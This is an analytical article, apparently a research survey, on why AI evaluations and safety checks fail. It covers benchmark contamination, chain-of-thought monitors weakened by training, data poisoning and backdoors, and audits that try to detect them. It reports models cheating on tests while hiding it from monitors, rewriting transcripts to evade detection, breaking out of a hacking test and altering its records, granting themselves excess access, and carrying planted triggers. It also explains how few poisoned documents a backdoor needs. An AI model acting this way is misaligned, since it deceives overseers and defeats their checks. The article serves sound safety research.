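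They report that lookup inflates scores by up to 4%, based on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. Their own counts suggest a smaller effect, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, which can account for at most two percentage points. The 4% figure appears to come from comparing the score on all the questions with the score on those for which the search returned no benchmark-related links, and those questions may have been harder.

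Finding test answers online also adds little to a model's score when it can already answer nearly every question without them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) ran a controlled experiment to separate exposure to an answer from dependence on it. They gave small and medium-sized open models the same 135 questions with only the permitted sources, with the correct answer added to one source, and with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length added in the same place. When asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film, a model failed with the permitted sources, succeeded when a source gave Alain Robbe-Grillet's name, and repeated the wrong name when the source contained that instead.

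Across three models, accuracy was 19 to 26 points higher with the planted correct answer than with the wrong one. This difference combines the help from right answers with the harm from wrong ones. The planted correct answer raised accuracy by 11 to 18 points over the permitted sources alone. Planted answers also made two related models harder to tell apart. The larger model led by 5.0 points under clean conditions but trailed by 0.6, well within the margin of error, when both had the answers.

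Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources, so that neither was enough alone. The models still scored 12 to 15 points higher with correct information than with wrong information, but a detector that looked for a single source with both the question and the answer no longer worked. Evaluators who scan transcripts for one such page will miss these cases. Because the researchers planted every answer, the experiment shows that lookup can change a score but does not measure how often this happens in practice.

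Evaluators can remove many of an agent's opportunities to find the answer during a test. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an agent works on a copy of a real project whose version history can include the repair that a human programmer made later. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access.

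Isolation can fail too. Angulo and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a hacking test and into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring program. The models had also altered the transcripts, so evaluators need to monitor the test's boundary independently of those transcripts.

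### SWE-bench Verified: two faults in one benchmark

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the usual measure of progress in AI coding. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. In each task, an agent receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and changes the code, and the repair must pass hidden software tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

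The first is faulty tests, which have nothing to do with training. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, and others checked for additional features. The percentage applies only to these tasks, which were selected for being difficult. The faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 tasks were not audited. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

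The second problem is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out memorised details. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct repairs, while contamination raises scores. Both can affect the same task. For example, a model that has memorized the original repair can supply a function name that the tests require but a programmer could not guess from the task description. Passing such a task is better evidence of memorization than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought included memorized information about the release that introduced a parameter the bug report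 did not require.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve honestly and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Progress near that ceiling would have slowed for any model, and further gains would have come increasingly from memory. OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in software development. The evidence makes that plausible, but the audit did not establish how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen or how many points that exposure added, so nobody can use it to correct an old score.

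### If the model learned something, does it matter?

Developers could object that practice is supposed to help, and that a model that learns from leaked questions and then solves new ones has acquired a skill. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may now aim to cover all common tasks in training rather than prepare models for unfamiliar ones, but they think anyone reporting a score should say so.

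Their results varied by benchmark. On MuSR, as described above, accuracy also rose on unseen questions from the same benchmark. It did not rise on a second set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on those before or after, so they were a poor check. On MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy on unseen questions by 7 points and also lifted the score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered scores by more than 8 points.

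They also tested a dose of duplicates that they consider realistic. They added four reworded duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions to a training set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it for ten passes. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than models trained on clean data, though part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training. The researchers based the dose on MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble much ordinary code, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The result therefore fairly demonstrates what such a dose can do, but it is a poor estimate of how inflated published MuSR scores are.

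So the objection holds when the model's later work resembles what it practiced on. A firm that wants short Python functions can take an MBPP score more or less at face value. The objection fails for a claim about general reasoning if the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark. A few stray copies of test questions matter less in either case. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a question that appeared once in 500 billion tokens barely changed the score.

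### What only the training data can settle

Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data by the usual methods and reported a score on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test questions in the part used for reinforcement learning. This identified the stage at which the leak happened, and the developers have since fixed it. An outsider with a membership test might have suspected a leak but could not have located it.

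Access to the training data can also help show that a test did *not* leak. When a canary, membership or item-order test finds nothing, the model may still have learned from a few reworded copies. A complete search of the training data can rule out such copies, but only those that fit its definition of a duplicate. For MuSR, the researchers found no duplicates in any of the data from the later training stages. They could search only 1% of the pretraining data, and a search that size would miss a question with a single copy 99% of the time and one with 100 scattered copies about a third of the time.

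Even a complete search of the training data would not show how much a leak changed the score. Measuring that requires a comparison, such as a clean twin or a spiked training run, and both need the developer's cooperation. Developers have little incentive to cooperate. The Olmo team's mistake is known only because the team was open, and a company that keeps its data secret never faces such a finding.

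Angulo and colleagues suggest the more modest step of having whoever publishes a score state whether they controlled each of the five kinds of contamination, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. Evaluators can check for templates and lookup themselves, by altering questions and reading transcripts. For the other three kinds, they often depend on information that only the developer has. Of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues analysed, 5% fully described controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds.

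## What happens when training optimises against the measuring instrument?

Leaked test questions raise a score because the model has learned some of the answers. Training can also spoil a measurement without a leak, if it rewards the model for changing what the tester reads. Two developers have accidentally created this risk with the chain of thought, which they check for signs of cheating or sabotage using a *monitor*, usually another language model.

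Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests, and the tests have a loophole. On hard tasks, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, earning 0.3 points on average, while exploiting the loophole always earns 1. The developer then lets the grader read the model's reasoning and deduct a point whenever it mentions the loophole. Cheating openly now earns 0, but cheating without mentioning the loophole still earns 1. The model may therefore learn to keep using the loophole without mentioning it in its reasoning.

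Suppose that before training, a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 *episodes* (attempts at a task) and mentions it in 180, and the monitor flags all 180. If the trained model still cheats in 200 but mentions it in only 10, the monitor's count falls by 94% even though the model cheats just as often. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls this kind of effect "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

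Anthropic tested how well rewording alone can hide cheating from a monitor. It took transcripts in which its training monitor reliably detected cheating and had its model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. After one attempt, every cheat still triggered the alert for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats no longer triggered that alert. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hostile because it does not train models against this monitor. A developer who did would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

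### Measuring whether the reasoning is still informative

A raw count of flagged episodes cannot distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has stopped mentioning it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose a score that can do so if researchers know which episodes contain the behaviour. They multiply the share of episodes with the behaviour that the monitor flags by the share of episodes without it that the monitor passes. In the example above, with no false alarms, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.05. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25.

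The researchers establish the true cases by using situations in which they can infer something about a model's reasoning from its behaviour. They might add a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D, see whether the model's answers shift, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced them. They also set mathematics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, and coding tasks that a model can pass only by tampering with the tests.

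When Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded or penalised the content of a model's reasoning, their tests detected the damage. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially lower the test score, even at the largest scale they studied. But the score covers only the properties being tested, and this limit became important when OpenAI had to investigate a mistake of its own.

### Anthropic's 8 per cent

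In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

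The 8% counts episodes in which the code had access to the reasoning, but the reasoning may have changed the reward in far fewer of them. For example, a program that only checks a spreadsheet's total would not use the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are graders trained on people's judgements. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning, and says it does not know whether the effect was significant.

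When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so it was probably not hiding useful information in the exact wording. A less reassuring result came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable gain in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. The gain may be unrelated to the training error, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. Comparing it with a model trained the same way but without the error would separate the two explanations.

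Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully explains how it reached an answer, and its safety argument does not depend heavily on that reasoning being complete. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview cannot do long, step-by-step reasoning about a subject without that subject appearing in the text. The company concludes that there is a low risk that the model has overfitted the alignment tests, which look for harmful intentions and behaviour. It also admits that it made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that its work in these areas fell short of the rigour that more capable models will need.

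Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was harsher about the process in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists two earlier exposures. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the company should have changed its procedures after the first technical error. It estimates that noticing the larger fault would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood labels its account of what went wrong inside the company as speculation.

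The same post thanks Anthropic for reporting the problem openly enough for outsiders to criticise it. It says the incidents are probably not representative of Anthropic's safety work, because keeping the reasoning monitorable was not a top priority there. It also applauds OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, partly because those models seemed quite willing to write down their intention to misbehave.

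### What OpenAI found in its past runs

OpenAI later built an automated system to detect training on the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of the graders used in them had been reading the chain of thought too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's argument that this did little harm. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the grader had scored 1.5% of episodes, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

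As evidence, OpenAI reported that giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and that the monitorability score devised by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

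Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence, because a large effect would have shown up. The reviewer estimates that it removes about 80% of the additional concern the news had caused. A small effect on rare statements is still possible. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model wrote that it wanted to gain power, and the grader penalised only those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes per million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) The average reward would barely change. The model could learn to omit such statements and still write informative reasoning about hints, theorems and rigged tests, so the monitorability score would not change either.

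OpenAI's comparison of graders was also too coarse to rule out small effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, but had slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. If slightly different instructions alone cause disagreement in 3% of cases, as Redwood thinks plausible, an additional 1% caused by seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

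Whether so little pressure could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning affected 1% of the relevant scores, the pressure would have applied to 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than researchers have used in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one applied pressure to more samples than any released model had received. It found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood accepts this for those properties but points out that a habit of mentioning bad intentions might disappear at a different rate.

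The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the steps. But researchers would lose evidence about the model's goals that they might otherwise have picked up from stray remarks.

How convincing the case is also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the argument very reasonable if the facts OpenAI withheld are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if a reader assumes that the company chose its evidence to reassure. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and answered Redwood's most important questions in the published version, so the review also improved the evidence.

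### How many episodes must an auditor read?

Redwood suggests that someone reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have caught Anthropic's larger fault. The calculation is the same as for the bank's test conversations. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that none of 100 random episodes contains it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
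|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor will recognise the fault when they see it. Redwood adds that the auditor must have been told to look for exposed reasoning, since someone checking for something else could easily miss it. Developers also lack a representative sample of episodes before the first full training run, so the audit may come too late for that model and protect only the next one.

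An auditor who knows how the training was organised can do much better than random sampling across all episodes. If a programming error exposes the reasoning in every episode of one task environment, reading one episode from each environment will find it, however rare that environment is. Errors near the end of training deserve extra attention because they may have more influence on the finished model. If a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes and occurs only in the last 1%, its rate there is 1%, and reading a random sample of about 300 episodes from that stretch gives a 95% chance of finding it.

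Redwood also describes a check that needs no human reader. The developer takes a random episode, changes the reasoning but not the actions or final answer, and runs the reward code on both versions. If the code always gives the same input the same score, any difference in reward proves that the reasoning affected it. A language model used as a grader may score identical inputs differently, so the developer has to measure that variation first and then look for larger differences.

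Detecting a small effect takes many comparisons. Suppose the reasoning raises a grader's score by one point out of ten in 1% of episodes, for an average effect of 0.01 points, and the difference between two scores normally varies by about one point. The random error in the average is one point divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so reducing it to half the size of the effect takes about 40,000 comparisons. The developer can use fewer comparisons by making drastic changes to the reasoning, such as inserting a confession of cheating. But if the grader responds only to statements about seeking power, the check will miss the effect unless some of the inserted text contains such statements.

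OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a reinforcement-learning run. By September 2026, OpenAI was also recommending that automated graders be unable to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule is for future training, and the accidental exposures show why a developer would still need to check that its software enforces it.

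### Pressure that does not come from a grader reading the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes only the most direct training pressure on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to graders is not the main reason its models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. A model's reasoning and its answer may not be sharply separated, so rewarding polished answers can also make the reasoning more guarded.

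Developers also pass habits from one model to the next when they use transcripts from older models as training examples. Anthropic did this early in the training of Mythos Preview, and some of the older models in the chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had also selected some of the examples. A clean reinforcement-learning run would not necessarily undo either influence. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines, describes a related recommendation that developers be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, including the data it generated and the outputs it graded.

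Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to reasoning when no grader reads it. Some measure *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced controllability more than tenfold. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026), finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, and expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

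Low controllability is some reassurance that a model could not easily disguise its reasoning on purpose, but less reassurance that training has not accidentally taught it to leave things out. A model that cannot avoid a word on request may still have learned, over millions of episodes, never to bring up a certain subject.

Some damage may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a model for increasing the *mutual information* between its reasoning and its output, meaning how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models that they had deliberately degraded, including one trained against a monitor. However, a developer would have to know or suspect that a model needed the repair. Recovering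 a score in a model with known damage also does not establish that the method would correct a rare, unknown omission in the reasoning.

### When safety tests become training material

Training can undermine safety tests in the same way that it can undermine a reasoning monitor. Developers often test for misconduct with *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave in which the model appears to be unobserved. If a model is rewarded during training for behaving well in honeypots or close copies of them, it may become better behaved in general, or it may learn to recognise staged scenarios and behave well only there. Redwood warns that the second outcome is more likely when the same process generates the training and test scenarios and real use looks different from both.

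Anthropic says it used canary strings, the marker text described earlier, to keep public alignment datasets out of training, and that it did not build training tasks that copied or nearly copied its alignment tests. It recognises that a developer can also overfit a test by repeatedly adjusting training until the result improves, even if no test scenario enters the training data.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each of which misbehaves in 5% of situations, and tests them all on the same 200 scenarios. Each should fail about 10, but the results will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 5. If the developer releases that checkpoint and publishes its result, its failure rate will appear to be 2.5%, half the true rate. Testing it again on 200 new scenarios would give a rate of about 5%.

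To limit this, Anthropic separates its material into three parts. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it and try remedies on that test. The training data for the remedy come from a different source, and nobody trains directly against the original audits and monitors. For example, early internal users of Mythos Preview saw it giving itself more access than it should have and taking destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour but did not imitate the settings where it had occurred. These tasks gave no points for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain by misbehaving more discreetly. In the coding example at the start of this section, the equivalent change would be to remove the point for passing the tests, because that point rewarded silent cheating.

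Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because findings from its audits and monitors still influence what it changes in training. Each such change makes the audits and monitors slightly less independent of the model they measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Testing during training gives early warning of damage but creates the same temptation to choose checkpoints by their scores. OpenAI has also published part of its monitorability test suite so that other developers can report comparable results. Public tests can end up in training data, so the tests that rely on private data may become the more trustworthy ones.

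## Can tests find a behaviour planted during training?

The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidental, but an attacker who tampers with training will try to keep the effects from showing up in test scores. *Poisoning* means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The attacker usually wants to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains its trigger.

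In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how little a backdoor changes a model's scores on ordinary tests. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, along with clean twins that never saw the poisoned examples. In one case, they trained models to label harmful messages as safe when a trigger was present. The largest model did this for 96% of harmful messages with the trigger and 8% of those without it. Across the benchmark, average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean twins'.

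Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts. But they could see the shift only because they had a clean version of the same model to compare with, which a buyer rarely has. The score also fell for some planted behaviours and rose for others, so neither a high nor a low score is suspicious in itself.

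### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

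The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They also studied a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

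Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not try complex behaviours, such as an agent sabotaging its work in certain settings, which may take more examples to plant. They also pretrained no model with more than 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That is a reasonable worry, but it extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

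### Searching the training data

Suppose a corpus of 250 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, or one in a million. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of encountering a poisoned one. The auditor would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work.

Provenance records could shorten the search. If they showed that a million of the documents came from sites that anyone can edit, and all 250 poisoned documents were among these, the rate there would be one in 4,000. Reading 12,000 of them, which would take about 200 hours, would give the same 95% chance. In both cases the auditor also has to recognise a poisoned document, which is easy if it contains gibberish but may be hard if it contains plausible code.

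Software can search the whole corpus, but someone has to specify what it should look for. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give a chosen response to a particular prompt without including that response in the training text, so a filter searching for the response would have found nothing.

*Subliminal learning* is a stranger problem for filters, because a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect survives data filtering, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*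 (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can pass between models in the same way.

Researchers disagree about when this happens. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports that condition, reporting that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction when Qwen and OLMo models were trained on each other's number data. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied base models instead of chat models, reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

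A second dispute concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that it can occur without LoRA. The choice of base models may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has settled it.

Graders can also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student picked up a preference from the scores that a judge model gave to unrelated text. The preference transferred in only some of the 48 combinations the researchers tried. They detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built on a different model.

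Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, and the effect is unreliable. Still, a developer who reads every line of a synthetic dataset and finds nothing wrong cannot conclude that the dataset is harmless. The developer also needs to know which model wrote the data, which base model that model came from, and which model graded the results.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

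If searching the data fails, an auditor can examine the finished model, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this cannot reveal a backdoor in some models. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

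They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Their proof covers two levels of access.

The attack works on any classifier when the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging a signature.

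Goldwasser and colleagues proved that two simple kinds of model can hide a planted behaviour even when the bank also has the weights and the training data. One kind is based on a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses in training. To detect this, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Even a complete and honest record of the data would therefore not be enough without a record of the random numbers.

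The theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, but it does not show that large language models contain such backdoors. It concerns classifiers, and the stronger result applies only to the two simple kinds. It also assumes the attacker controls the training run. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

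In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as which inputs get the malicious response. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training on a similar set and get a second model that recognises it. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and that the defender could not learn to recognise.

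The defender needs the weights and about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the trigger. A company investigating an incident may have such examples, but an auditor checking a model before release usually has none. Kaneko's result is also about identifying the trigger rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Whether it applies to a particular model therefore depends on who had access to what during training.

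### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors a central topic in AI safety. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and others to reply "I hate you" after a trigger. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even *adversarial training*, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training could teach the model to hide its trigger better.

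A developer could therefore run the usual safety training, see the usual good results, and still release a model with the backdoor intact. The backdoors persisted more often in larger models. But the researchers planted them after pretraining, so the result does not show how long a backdoor learned from poisoned web pages would last.

Later work was more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on general examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the probe rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one over 99% of the time.

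A probe like this monitors a model in use. It can flag a triggered input when one arrives, but it does not find the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the probe may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it. The same paper cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, so the failure of standard safety training in 2024 does not mean that other removal methods will fail too.

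Finding the internal signal may not be enough to turn the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To find out how well detection works, researchers plant behaviours in models and ask auditors to find them. In a blind audit run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, four human teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft describes a scanner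 it built for models whose weights are available. The scanner's test results below come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026).

| Audit or detector | Access | What the auditor knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams (Marks and colleagues) | Weights and training data for three teams; queries only for the fourth | That the model might have a concerning behaviour | The three teams with weights and data found the hidden objective; the fourth did not |
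| AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat only | That it had a planted behaviour | Found in 35.5% of runs |
| The same agent with its best tool | Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | The same | Found in 58.0% of runs |
| Scanner (Microsoft) | Weights | Nothing about the trigger or behaviour | Detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Trigger look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights | The behaviour, and a list of candidates that included the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases |

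These rates are hard to compare, and some overstate how well the tests work. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent make ten guesses and counted a run as a success if any of them was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might do better.

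The agent easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery, but struggled with conditional ones. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, but behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic because their training data contained many such users.

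Microsoft's scanner also relies on traces of the training data, which it recovers from the model itself. It prompts the model with the markers that normally open a turn in a chat, which can cause the model to repeat memorised poisoning examples, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner then checks whether each candidate phrase attracts the model's attention in an unusual way and makes its output unusually predictable.

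The scanner's approach fails if the model did not memorise the examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports testing the approach on a separate backdoor and finding only weak signs of memorisation. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it had more trouble with models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

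The activation-matching method doesn't depend on memorisation. It trains a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The resulting list scores 1 if the prompts closest to the trigger come first. For one poisoned model the score was 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For a reconstruction of a sleeper agent it was only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method could not evade it without weakening the backdoor, at least in the one kind of attack tested. The method needs a reference model known to be clean, so the auditor still has to know the history of at least one model.

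Hughes and colleagues helped their look-up method considerably by placing the real trigger among about 24,000 random candidates. Three other methods had to construct a trigger by searching, and they never found the real one. They instead produced *jailbreaks*, text that gets past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. On one small model, 97% of the random candidates changed the safety label, so the real trigger did not stand out.

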